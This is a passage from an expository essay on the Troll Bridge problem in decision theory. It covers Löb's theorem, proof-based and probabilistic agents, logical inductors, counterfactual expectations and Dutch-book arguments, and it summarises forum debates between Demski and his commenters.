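Exploration does not correct this belief. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds, so that it crosses at random in 0.5% of them. If it stays in all the others, every crossing ends in an explosion, which is consistent with the proof. If it instead crossed whenever it was not exploring, it would cross safely in 99% of rounds and get blown up in 0.5%, averaging about 9.9 per crossing, so its experience would support crossing too.

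### A learner that does no logic

Those two habits fully explain the behavior of a plain reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. It doesn't need a chicken rule, because it doesn't use proofs, but it does have to explore. If it starts with a high estimate for crossing, it crosses, gets its 10, and keeps crossing. If it starts with a low estimate, it crosses only when it explores, and each explosion confirms that estimate.

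Some of these learners never cross, which resembles Troll Bridge. Demski argues that it is a different problem, because a learner with the right starting beliefs has no difficulty crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he says that in a genuine Troll Bridge the agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and it must still be true in some sense that it could cross safely. He would not object to an agent that refused to cross because it thought PA was probably inconsistent.

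A harsher troll makes every reinforcement learner fail. It blows up the bridge unless the agent already has a history of good crossings to justify another one. No agent can build that history, because the first crossing always ends in an explosion. This version passes the first test and fails the second. An agent is right to stop crossing if every attempt ends in an explosion, and Demski sees nothing wrong with how it reasons.

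*Musings on Exploration* takes the complaint further and argues that any troll that punishes exploration is unfair. Its author goes through the standard ways of handling the trade-off between trying new actions and using what one knows, and finds that a troll can target almost all of them:

- If the agent explores at random, the troll waits for the random rounds.
- If the agent deliberately overestimates actions it has not tried, the troll punishes the crossings that result. An agent that starts with a low enough estimate of the bridge can then settle on staying.
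- If the agent adds a bonus for what it might learn, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the bonus is large.

The only exception on the list was Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. This method has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. After a commenter objected that it is still a kind of randomness, the author conceded that a troll could punish any crossing that was not the agent's top-ranked action.

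The essay compares exploration to a randomised trial, which tests a treatment by assigning it at random. No agent should expect to do well in an environment that interferes with exactly those trials. That seems right about learners, but the agent with rules 1 to 3 makes no random crossings. If PA is sound, this agent never makes a crossing that its troll would punish, and it refuses to cross because of a rule it never uses.

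Demski does not think reinforcement learning resolves the problem. A very capable learner would presumably come to reason logically within its learned model. He finds it plausible that such a learner would handle the bridge successfully, because training would eliminate the models that failed there. That would still leave open how a logical reasoner ought to think about the bridge.

### A market in mathematical statements

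The exploring agent treats a newly found proof as evidence and revises its probabilities in the ordinary way. Demski admits that this is a poor model of uncertainty about mathematics and suggests logical induction instead.

A logical inductor works like a stock market in which the traders are programs and proofs arrive over time. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the statement's probability. Prices count as a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. An agent can choose its actions by these prices, but it still needs to explore. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why with the 5-and-10 problem. Nobody observes what an untaken action would have paid, so a trader that bets wrongly on the result of taking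 the $10 may never lose money.

Demski claims that such an agent, facing one troll bridge after another, eventually notices the proof based on Löb's theorem and stops crossing. Before that, it might cross for a long time and collect 10 on every trip. By the standards of ordinary learning, it would have overwhelming evidence that the bridge was safe. He leaves the proof of this claim out of *Troll Bridge* because it is more complicated than the others.

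In an earlier discussion under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), the researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he did not believe the argument, though he had not thought it through carefully. He suggested testing it by asking what happens when a trader who holds 90% of the market's initial wealth badly wants the agent to cross and tries to make it do so.

Demski answered that it depends on how the market prices proven statements. If prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement has a proof, a proof that crossing is bad eliminates the rich trader immediately. If prices approach 100% quickly but don't jump there, he expected the same result, but he could see how the difference might prevent the proof from working and thought someone should check.

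*Passing Troll Bridge* follows up on that exchange in detail. The agent gets 1 for getting across, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying, and the troll punishes only exploration. The post concludes that the market whose prices jump "probably converges to failure". It also describes a loophole that appears to lead the standard kind of logical inductor to failure.

The loophole is in the rule that stops traders from betting more than they can afford to lose. Once a statement has a proof, buying it carries no risk, so the rule no longer limits how much of it a trader can buy. A trader can wait for the proof and then buy as many shares as the largest number it can name, which makes everyone else's money negligible, including that of Christiano's rich trader. A proof that crossing ends badly would therefore set the price and keep the agent off the bridge, except for its random crossings, which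 do end badly. The proof would thus make its conclusion true, as Löb's theorem requires.

The post then closes the loophole by limiting how many shares a trader can buy in a day, even when the trade carries no risk. It gives a large budget to one trader, called the enforcer, which buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. If the enforcer's money lasts, the price never falls below about 50.5 cents, and the agent keeps crossing because staying is worth only 0.5.

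To stop this, the other traders have to sell the enforcer shares for 51 cents or less, and they lose money on average because most of those shares turn out to be worth $1. The post's author is confident, by analogy with gambler's ruin results, that these traders will almost certainly go broke before the enforcer if the enforcer starts with enough money, but has no proof. The argument also assumes that the proof search does not tend to report explosions sooner than safe crossings. If it reported every explosion promptly and most of the safe crossings late, the enforcer could go bankrupt.

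So neither side has a complete proof. *Passing Troll Bridge* gives good reason to think that a standard logical inductor can fail, but Demski makes the stronger claim that it always eventually fails. If the gambler's-ruin conjecture is right, the modified market fails Demski's first test for a genuine Troll Bridge, because whether its agent crosses depends on how much money the enforcer starts with.

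### Less than full trust in proofs

The modified market crosses because there is now a limit on how far a proof can move its prices. A simpler agent could do something similar by keeping a little doubt about everything it has proved.

Suppose that after finding a proof of B, the agent still gives B only a 99.9% chance of being true. B is false only if the agent crosses and is safe, so the agent gives that combination a probability of 0.001. If it gives itself a 0.2% chance of crossing, then it thinks a crossing has a 50% chance of being safe. With the tiny penalty, it expects about 5 from crossing, so it crosses by rule 3. The argument inside PA can then no longer go from "the agent has proved B and crosses" to "it crossed by rule 1", and without that step there is no proof of "□B implies B".

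A comment on *Musings on Exploration* notes that Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". Löb's argument repeatedly draws a conclusion from two provable statements. If each statement has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of 0.90, which is below the threshold.

Demski accepts that looseness can block the proof, but objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that it does so by luck. An agent that takes 99.9 cents for a bet paying a dollar on a proved statement is giving money away. Every principle of good belief he knows of favours closing that 0.1-cent gap, which would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse. He calls the agent's remaining doubt an "unprincipled exception", although he thinks the approach is worth pursuing, especially if someone finds a better reason for looseness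 in this case.

The modified market has a mild form of the same defect. Its limit on daily purchases makes prices respond slowly to proofs, and some traders could exploit the delay, so the market is not strictly a logical inductor. This may matter little, since the post argues that every theorem in the original paper on logical induction still holds for the modified market. But the market was designed for this one problem, and the post calls it a "horribly hacky solution".

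A reader of *Pitfalls with Proofs* proposed instead that the agent trust its proofs completely but allow for its own mistakes, so that even a proof about its action makes the action only 99.9% likely. Casper replied, citing Demski, that this can also block the proofs but is ad hoc. The reader was not persuaded, because any real agent should expect that something might go wrong between its decision and its action, whatever policy its designer intended.

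This is a fair answer to the charge of being ad hoc, but how far it helps depends on what the troll punishes and how large the penalty is. If the troll punishes only rule 1, an accidental crossing is safe. The agent might then prove B, cross by accident and get 10, and that possibility blocks the proof. Suppose the agent gives PA a 1% chance of being inconsistent, and otherwise expects to cross only by accident, 0.1% of the time. About one crossing in eleven is then safe. With the tiny penalty, the agent expects about 0.9 from crossing, so it crosses on purpose. With a penalty of 10, it expects about −8 and can still reason its way to staying, though it now sees an explosion as a risk rather than a certainty. If the troll also counts an accident as a dumb reason, accidental crossings are just like random exploration, and the proof works again.

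## Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

The five-line agent and the agent that weighs probabilities both refuse to cross a bridge that would have held. Neither makes a logical error, since the statement B, that crossing leads to −10, has a valid proof and is true of an agent that never crosses. Any fault in these agents must therefore be somewhere other than in the proof.

Demski thinks the agent's reasoning is faulty, and argued about it at length with readers in the comments on *Troll Bridge*. Several of them thought the agent was reasoning well.

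### A belief that supports itself

Demski first objects that the agent could just cross and be fine. He finds it absurd for the agent to be certain that the bridge will collapse, and more absurd that it believes this, in some sense, just because it believes it.

The circularity is in how B comes to be true. B is true because the agent stays, the agent stays because it has proved B, and it can prove B because it would stay if it had such a proof. This differs from the usual circular argument, which assumes its own conclusion. Löb's theorem is valid, and the proof of B does not assume B. If the danger were rotten planks instead, the planks would be rotten whatever the agent concluded from the evidence.

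Demski also objects that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. In practice the agent does badly, because it gives up 10 to avoid an explosion that would not have happened.

Sauer, a commenter, thought that good odds gave the agent "a reason that doesn't betray an inconsistency", so it should cross. Demski agreed that crossing seems right. He replied that the proof removes the good odds, which explains why the agent refuses to cross but does not make refusing sensible.

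### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the bridge to the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. Here smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Cancer lowers utility by 100 units and smoking raises it by 1.

The expected value is 1 − 90 = −89 for someone who smokes and −10 for someone who abstains, so EDT ranks abstaining higher. But abstaining does not remove a lesion. If the chance of having one is p, smoking yields 1 − 100p and abstaining yields −100p, so smoking is better by 1 whatever p is. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses this second calculation. Broadly defined, CDT includes any theory that ranks actions by a separate notion of what would happen if the agent took them.

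At the bridge, an inconsistency in PA plays the role of the lesion. It would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge, just as the lesion makes people smoke and gives them cancer. In both problems the agent avoids an action because taking it would be evidence of the inconsistency or the lesion, and most people find that advice absurd. Demski explains the similarity by saying that EDT and proof-based decision theory both evaluate an action as if it were an observation.

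He thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original is set up. A well-known defence of EDT points out one weakness in the original, which is that a smoker can usually feel the urge to smoke. Once she knows she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. The agent at the bridge cannot use this defence because it would have to know, before acting, that its logic is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

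Another difference makes the agent that weighs probabilities look worse than the smoker. The link between smoking and the lesion already exists when the smoker starts to think about it, but the agent partly creates the link between crossing and disaster. Crossing is a sure sign of inconsistency only because the agent refuses to cross in every other case.

### The case for staying

A commenter called Gurkenglas replied that the reasoning looks sane when written differently. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up, so the agent had better not cross.

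This is a short version of the argument from Gödel's theorem, and it does not rely on the agent's readiness to believe B. Demski agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he did not find it obviously sane.

Gurkenglas also disputed the complaint about control, using the example of a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. It seems more natural to say that the man's insanity would make him jump than that he chooses whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski answered that the agent checks what its action implies and chooses accordingly, which is how one would act if the action controlled those things. He was not accusing the agent of holding a mistaken theory of causes. A defender of CDT makes the same criticism of EDT, that it behaves as if correlation were causation, and a defender of EDT would not accept that description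 either.

For the five-line agent, the implication runs both ways: PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

Another commenter used this kind of link to defend the agent's view of what would happen if it crossed. If PA is sound, it can neither prove nor refute that the agent crosses. The commenter held that supposing such a statement should amount to adding it to PA as an axiom, just as supposing the axiom of choice turns the set theory ZF into ZFC. Adding the axiom that the agent crosses leaves only the models of PA (the structures in which its axioms hold) where "PA is inconsistent" is true, and the bridge blows up in all of them.

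The mathematics is right, but the remaining models are peculiar. They contain elements larger than every ordinary number, and one of these elements satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no real proof. These models are the right ones for studying what PA can rule out, but it is much less clear that they describe what would happen if a program running on an ordinary computer returned "cross". The commenter's principle also assumes that the agent's method is correct, because adding the action as an axiom is just what a proof-based agent does.

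Another reader wrote a speech in which the agent defends itself by claiming that anything can control the consistency of PA. If a rolling ball stopped and also kept rolling, PA would be inconsistent. People dismiss this because they trust PA, but an agent that uses PA has to allow that PA may be inconsistent. Similarly, the agent would make PA inconsistent by doing something its source code implies it will not do.

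Demski rejected the example of the ball. PA proves that the ball does not both stop and keep rolling, so an agent using PA can rule this out without knowing whether PA is consistent. But the agent cannot rule out that a proof of a contradiction exists. The reader later drew a similar distinction between two ways of stating consistency. For each statement, PA proves that the statement is not both true and false, but PA does not prove the coded statement that no proof of a contradiction exists.

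Losing the ball does not settle whether refusing to cross is a mistake, because the agent cannot exclude crossing in the way it excludes the ball. Demski said he had no direct objection to the idea that one could control PA's consistency by doing what PA proves one will not do, but he objected to the circularity and the poor results. The reader answered that the agent is right about the kind of agent it is. An agent built to act only if it could be sure of its own consistency would never act, through no fault of its own, because no such certainty exists. This is a good defence of an agent that insists on proof, but not of one that is willing to take risks.

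### Sacrificing a queen

In his first reply to Gurkenglas, Demski proposed the principle that an agent predicting the consequences of an action should almost never rely on the thought "I would have to be insane to do that". He gave the example of a chess player who sees that she can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She then reflects that only poor players move their queens into danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She concludes that she would bungle it too, so she doesn't move the queen.

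The player has given up a win. On Demski's principle, she should first judge the move by its consequences, and only then decide whether a poor player would make it. Otherwise, a move can look insane only because she avoids it.

Gurkenglas did not think the player was necessarily wrong. If she has only some evidence that the sacrifice works, the rule of thumb that queen sacrifices usually fail is a fair reason not to play it. If an agent that requires proof can prove that such sacrifices fail, it is right to avoid them. Gurkenglas asked for a game like chess in which reasoning this way makes such an agent score worse than some other agent.

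Demski accepted that the rule of thumb can outweigh mere evidence. But he said that a player who thinks a move is probably bad should not then count the imagined move as a further sign that she is a bad player, and so predict worse play after it. As an example, he suggested a chess game in which the opponent is the troll and a strategy is the bridge. The opponent knows the player well, and defeats the strategy if he thinks she chose it for a dumb reason but lets it work otherwise. Demski acknowledged that this is Troll Bridge restated in chess terms.

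Gurkenglas then argued that one's own moves really can be evidence about one's later play. Suppose a player's skill varies from day to day. After a few dumb moves she should stop relying on her skill, and she can work this out in advance. Gurkenglas gave a more detailed case, in which three parts of a player vote on each move and nobody knows how much weight each part has:

- One part plays good chess. It gives moves A and B an 80% chance of winning and move C a 75% chance, provided that it controls the later moves.
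- One part likes moving big pieces. It strongly favours C, slightly favours B and gives nothing to A. It would ruin the plan that A and B begin.
- One part tries to win, taking the other two into account.

The last part should vote for A and against B, although the good chess player rates them equally. If B wins, that suggests the lover of big pieces has a lot of weight and will spoil the moves that follow. A wins only if the other two parts can outvote the lover of big pieces. So it is right to treat the choice of B as a bad sign.

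Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to predict dumb moves after a dumb-looking one, and that the bridge argument makes sense too if it works the same way. He still maintained that the prediction is unreasonable when the move looks dumb only because of the prediction. In that case the player has no prior reason to distrust the move. She thinks it is bad because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects this because she thinks the move is bad. Demski admitted that he had no natural example of someone reasoning this way.

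The remaining question was whether the agent at the bridge has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on circular reasoning. Demski could see an argument that the agent that needs proof does have one. Such an agent never takes risks and cannot know that crossing is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong with it. The argument from Gödel's theorem supports this.

Demski suggested concentrating on the agent that weighs probabilities. This agent is different because it can cross as a calculated risk, so it has no prior reason to regard crossing as dumb. Even if it thought that crossing was more likely dumb than not, it should not be certain. Some payoffs, with a safe crossing best and an explosion worst, should therefore make the risk worth taking. According to the proof, none do, and Demski called this agent's reasoning "absolutely circular". The exchange ended there. Gurkenglas's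 examples do not answer the charge of circularity, because in each of them the player has some independent information about her skill.

### What an observer may infer

One commenter suggested that the agent's inference is correct for an outside observer. Someone who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But when the agent is deciding what to do, the commenter argued, it should consider only what its action would cause, not what else the action logically implies. The consistency of the logic controls the agent's behaviour, not the other way round. Demski said that this was the problem he was pointing at.

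Defenders of the agent are right that crossing would be good evidence of inconsistency. The critics also have a point, since they deny only that the agent should use this evidence to choose.

A reader worried that the distinction would also forbid good reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. It seems sane to think, "If I cross, I must have proved that it is safe, so it is safe, so I'll cross." The reply was that nobody needs this argument, because the bridge can be proved safe without mentioning the agent. By stipulation, a proof of safety would make the bridge safe, so by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

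According to one reply, crossing is not justified even when the bridge is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. That condition also holds when the bridge is unsafe and the agent is not going to cross, because both halves of the "if and only if" are false, and staying is still the right decision.

This reply works when the two halves just happen to agree. But if the bridge keeper runs the agent's program and secures the bridge only when the program returns "cross", the case is Newcomb's problem with a bridge in place of the second box, and an agent should cross. An agent that considered only what its action physically causes would stay off that bridge if it thought the keeper had probably left it unsafe, and it would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Setting aside every logical implication, as the commenter proposed, would therefore give up the result that first made proof-based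 agents attractive.

The two cases look alike formally. PA proves that the second box is full if and only if the agent takes one box, and that PA is inconsistent if and only if the five-line agent crosses. But the contents of the box depend on the agent's program, and the consistency of PA doesn't. A program that takes both boxes finds the second box empty, because the predictor runs that program too. If we instead replace the five-line agent with a program that just returns "cross", PA stays as it was and the new program gets 10.

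This supports the critics, but the test is for a designer who can choose among programs, while the agent has only one program with which to reason about its options. Gurkenglas suggested adding to logic an ordering that records which facts cause which, so that an agent could accept only proofs that never go from an effect to its cause. Such an agent could reason from its choice to the predictor, but not back to the consistency of PA. Nobody in the discussion worked the idea out, and it would have to fill the gap that Eisenstat had already noticed when he compared logic with Bayesian networks.

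### What counts as a bad reason

The troll story depends on the idea of crossing for a dumb reason, and some of the dispute is about what that means. Demski reports discussions in which defenders of proof-based decision theory accepted that the agent's action settles whether PA is consistent. They concluded that the agent's reasoning is fine and the problem is unfair. Whether Demski counts the example against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether he thinks it unreasonable for the agent to believe that it controls PA's consistency.

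But it is hard to argue that the troll in the original problem unfairly discriminates against the agent, because every program that crosses gets the same payoff, whatever its reasons. Defenders can still say that the agent reasons well and is unlucky in its circumstances.

Other trolls do discriminate. One commenter could not find a definition of "bad reason" under which evidential agents must fail but other agents need not. If a bad reason is an irrational one, or the chicken rule, the commenter thought an evidential agent could cross by deciding that it was generally reasonable and then not thinking about the bridge any further. Demski objected that thinking more is usually a good idea, so the agent needs a reason to stop. If that reason comes from the proof about the troll, the agent is already in trouble.

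The commenter also proposed that a crossing is bad when the agent expects a good outcome despite a proof that the outcome will be bad. Suppose an agent estimates, by any method, what would happen if it crossed and if it stayed, then takes the better option. Suppose also that it expects more than −10 from staying. If PA proves B and the agent still crosses, it must have expected more than −10 from crossing despite the proof. The troll then blows up the bridge, which makes B true. So □B implies B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

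This catches agents that use CDT as well as those that use EDT. If the troll goes only by whether the proof exists, and ignores what the agent expects, the argument needs no facts about the agent at all:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and someone crosses.
2. The troll's condition holds, so the bridge blows up.
3. So a proof that crossing leads to −10 would make it true that crossing leads to −10.
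4. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists.

The troll's condition therefore always holds. This bridge explodes under every agent that crosses, including a program that simply returns "cross", even though the rule sounds selective. An agent is right to refuse to cross it, so the refusal cannot count against any decision theory.

Demski answered that defining "bad" in this way begs the question. The example was meant to test whether to judge actions by provable implication, and the troll punishes anyone who judges them by something else. He later told the same commenter that this reasoning amounts to insisting that not crossing is correct. He contrasted such cases with the usual argument, in which the agent has a completely correct description of its situation and still seems to mishandle it.

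Demski's own procedure is to start from a particular decision theory and choose a notion of "bad" that its supporters should accept. For someone who thinks actions should be evaluated by proofs, an inconsistency in PA is a natural choice. A proof-based agent would regard an inconsistency as bad news in most situations, because the agent could not rely on its future self to choose well. Demski offered no general definition he was happy with. One candidate was that an agent's reason is bad if, by the agent's own way of evaluating consequences, its actions will turn out badly, but he found this ambiguous in cases such as the chicken rule.

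Designing the troll around a particular theory is legitimate as long as some program could do well in the resulting problem. This is true of both the original troll and the one that punishes the probability-weighing agent for following rule 1. But each version is evidence only against the theory it was designed for.

### Whether the problem is too hard

An agent's reasoning at the bridge might be defective even if no better way of reasoning is available. Demski mentions in *Troll Bridge* that the problem may simply be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to this kind of proof. He told the commenter who had compared the supposition to adding an axiom that he was much more inclined to call the problem too hard than to call the agent's picture of what would happen perfectly reasonable. He was equally reluctant to say that reasonable uncertainty would make the problem go away.

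He does not claim that such cases are common. They might matter if alien superintelligences tried to trick a human-built AI, but that is not one of his main concerns. He uses the bridge as a simple test of theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently, because it is hard to work out what such a theory implies in a complex real situation. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he still called the problem "real and concerning" and thought EDT agents were doing "silly things" there.

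Calling the problem too hard is less convincing because the agent fails through a part of its program that it needs. All of Demski's examples of the problem depend on a version of the chicken rule. Without that rule, the agent is again open to the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. A designer could drop the rule safely only with a different way of keeping such proofs out.

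## Letting expectations about actions depart from what is proved

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes another way to keep spurious proofs from affecting the agent's choice, which is to stop using proofs to determine what an action would lead to. Demski's agent gives each action both the conditional expectation that EDT uses and a counterfactual expectation, the utility it thinks it would get if it took the action. It chooses by the counterfactual expectation. A proof that crossing implies U = −10 forces the conditional expectation of crossing down to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay the same.

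An agent that chooses this way follows CDT in the broad sense, and Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Demski was sceptical for a long time because the argument seemed to depend on an account of which counterfactuals are correct, and he didn't believe anyone could supply one.

### Counterfactuals without a correct answer

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) shows what such an account would have to explain. It considers an updateless agent that calculates expected utilities instead of searching for proofs. To evaluate a policy, the agent has to suppose that its own program returns that policy, which is logically impossible for every policy except the one the program actually returns. The paper leaves open which laws of logic would fail under an impossible supposition and how that failure would affect other programs. It concludes that updateless decision theory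 needs a deeper understanding of logical counterfactuals.

Demski gradually realised that Eisenstat did not think a decision theory had to answer them. He compares this to the invention of probability theory. Someone who began by looking for the objectively correct degree of belief in every statement would have got nowhere. Probability theory requires only that an agent's probabilities fit together, so that the chance of rain and the chance of no rain add up to 1. The subjective theory of counterfactuals is likewise a search for a few constraints that rational counterfactual beliefs, such as beliefs about "what would happen if I crossed", must satisfy, and it allows any beliefs that satisfy them.

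Demski contrasts this with the inferential theory, which he sees as the core intuition behind EDT. It treats a supposed action as one more piece of information. A Bayesian agent updates on it, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom. If the agent has already proved "if I cross, U = −10" and now supposes that it crosses, U = −10 follows by ordinary logic. The agent's expectations about an action therefore have to match what it has proved about that action, and Demski expects almost any version of the theory to fail at the bridge.

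At the other extreme is what he calls permissive CDT. Write C(Y|X) for "if X were the case, Y would be". The permissive theory has one basic axiom:

C(Y|X) and X together imply Y.

Counterfactuals have to match reality for the action the agent takes. An agent that believes it would get 10 by crossing has to give up that belief if it crosses and gets −10, but nothing refutes the belief if it stays. Casper describes the same proposal in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, but he lists this axiom under the inferential theory. In Demski's account, the axiom belongs to the permissive theory and requires far less than the inferential theory does.

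A permissive agent doesn't need a chicken rule, because its counterfactual expectations are defined even for actions it knows it will not take. In the 5-and-10 problem, it may prove that it won't take the $10, and therefore that taking it implies a payoff of 0, and still expect that taking it would yield $10. Demski also leaves out forced exploration, which would sooner or later make the agent go off the cliff. His agent experiments only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the loss from experimenting.

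### Where the bridge proof breaks

The Troll Bridge proof relies on the step that an agent who has proved that crossing leads to −10 would cross only if its logic were inconsistent. This step fails for an agent that chooses by counterfactual expectations, because it may cross for an ordinary reason despite such a proof.

Demski's proof of concept is an agent whose counterfactual expectations happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The attempted proof now goes as follows:

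1. Suppose PA proves B. The agent's conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectations are still 10 and 0, so it crosses.
3. Its crossing is no sign that PA is inconsistent, so there is no reason to conclude that the bridge blows up.
4. "□B implies B" therefore doesn't follow, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

One can also check directly that PA does not prove B for this agent. PA can prove from the agent's code that it crosses, so B is equivalent to "U = −10". Under the original troll's rule, that is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which PA does not prove if it is sound. So the agent never has the proof supposed in line 1, which would have lowered its conditional expectation. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent, its conditional expectation of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, close to the counterfactual 10. The two expectations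 differ greatly only under the false supposition that PA proves B.

This is a weak example of reasoning, because an agent whose expectations are fixed at 10 and 0 is just the program that returns "cross" with two numbers attached, and everyone agreed that such a program gets across. One reader of the post asked how the counterfactual part of the agent was supposed to think, and did not accept an unrevisable belief in +10 as an answer. An agent could believe in −10 just as firmly. The reader thought Demski had put the right conclusion into the agent's starting beliefs and skipped everything that makes the problem confusing.

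An agent that works out its expectations from its beliefs is harder to protect, even with only the permissive axiom. Suppose that its counterfactual expectation of crossing is an average of the possible payoffs, weighted by the probabilities it gives to statements such as C(U = 10|cross). Suppose also that it respects logic and has proved B:

1. The agent is certain that it will not both cross and get 10.
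2. By the axiom, if C(U = 10|cross) is true and the agent crosses, it gets 10. So the agent gives probability 0 to C(U = 10|cross) and "I cross" both being true.
3. If the agent is certain that it is about to cross, it must give C(U = 10|cross) probability 0. The same goes for every payoff except −10.
4. Its counterfactual expectation of crossing is then −10. If it expects 0 from staying, it stays.

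If the agent always knows what it is about to do, a proof of B stops it from crossing unless PA is inconsistent, so the original argument works again. An agent that is unsure of its action can still give some probability to crossing safely. If it gives itself a 50% chance of crossing, it can set C(U = 10|cross) as high as 50%. The expected utility of crossing is then at most about 5 if an explosion has a utility just below 0, and at most 0 if an explosion has a utility of −10. Demski lists as an open question which axioms allow a permissive agent to pass Troll Bridge and which lead it to fail as EDT does.

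### Betting against a divided agent

If counterfactual expectations could be almost anything, an agent could expect to cross every bridge safely. Demski derives his main constraint on them from a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent willingly accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. He argues that a bookmaker can construct one against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations of an action differ, if the agent assigns the action some probability.

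In one version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresees that the agent will take only the big box, and nothing otherwise. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will take only the big box. When it considers an action, it treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so its counterfactual expectation is 0.5 × $10 = $5 for taking only the big box and $6 for taking both. Its conditional expectation for taking only the big box is $10, because the predictor is never wrong.

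1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a contract for $2. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays whatever is in it minus $5. If the agent takes both, the contract pays nothing.
2. The agent isn't choosing yet, so it values the contract by its ordinary probabilities. There is a 50% chance that it takes one box, and then the contract pays 10 − 5 = $5. The contract is worth $2.50, so the agent buys it.
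3. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. If the agent took one box, it would now expect to find $5 there, and the contract would pay nothing on average. If it took both, the contract would pay nothing at all. Selling looks better in either case, so the agent sells.

The agent has lost $1 whichever action it takes. The bookmaker needed to know only the agent's own expectations and probabilities. The agent saw nothing new between buying the contract and selling it back, so it can't justify the sale by what it learned. In any case, an agent that will want to sell a contract back at a loss whatever it learns should not buy it.

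An earlier version of Demski's argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, notes that the possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent above thought it had only a 1% chance of taking one box, it would pay at most about 10 cents for the contract. If it were certain to take both, there would be no bet to offer. Demski concedes that for an agent that knows its action, the argument shows only that the two expectations must agree about that action. A defender of CDT can accept this, since CDT and EDT agree that taking both boxes yields $1 and disagree only about the untaken option. Demski answers that realistic agents rarely know for certain what they will do, and that a decision theory is also supposed to advise agents that don't already follow it.

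A commenter raised a harder case, in which the agent takes one box only when a random process overrides its choice. These overrides give the contract its value. If the agent sells the contract when it chooses both boxes, it gives up nothing, because the contract is worthless whenever that choice goes through. Demski agreed that this agent escapes the loss, but said that CDT still recommends the losing trade for the action it takes when overridden. His remaining criticism is that CDT gives bad advice, which is weaker than showing that the agent is sure to lose money.

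In academic philosophy, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument against causal decision theory. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes two scenarios in which an agent who follows the theory voluntarily loses money. In the first, the agent makes a single choice and loses money on average. The second extends this to a Dutch book with bets at different times.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned the whole method in the comments on Demski's post. She asked why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent if nobody in its environment can make those trades. She thinks standards for belief should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness. He still gives weight to Dutch books because they keep leading to principles that seem right for other reasons, but he said he would welcome a formal link to more practical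 criteria.

Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in real situations, but that the agent should not calculate the counterfactual ones from the conditional ones. The two can then differ within a supposition such as "PA proves B". Although the Dutch-book argument is an argument against agents that disagree with EDT, Demski does not conclude that agents should use EDT, because it fails at the bridge. Eisenstat favoured something like the permissive theory for a while, but came to accept the Dutch-book argument.

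### An agent that never learns to take one box

Demski thinks the permissive theory also fails as a theory of learning. Suppose an agent faces the same $1 and $10 boxes in round after round, and forms its expectations with a logical inductor, the market described earlier in which traders bet on statements. Let p be the probability that it takes one box. Two groups of traders have different views about the payoffs:

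| View | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the contents are fixed | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical: the contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

The physical traders start with most of the money. If the market assigns probability 1 to the agent taking both boxes, then p = 0 and the two groups agree that taking both pays $1. They disagree only about the action the agent does not take, so the round provides no evidence about which group is right.

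A round with p = ½ looks more informative. The physical traders expect $5 from one box and $6 from both, while the logical traders expect $10 and $1. The logical traders will be right about whichever action the agent takes, so one would expect them to grow rich and teach the agent to take one box.

Demski argues that they don't, because bets on what would have happened stay open after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10. The price of the one-box payoff moves to 10, as the logical traders predicted. But the agent is now known to have taken one box, so p = 1, and the physical traders bet that taking both boxes would have paid $11. They dominate the market, so the price of the untaken option moves to 11. It can stay there permanently, because nobody will ever observe that option's payoff, and the logical traders have probably lost whatever they bet on $1. With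 ordinary conditional bets, the market would have refunded them.

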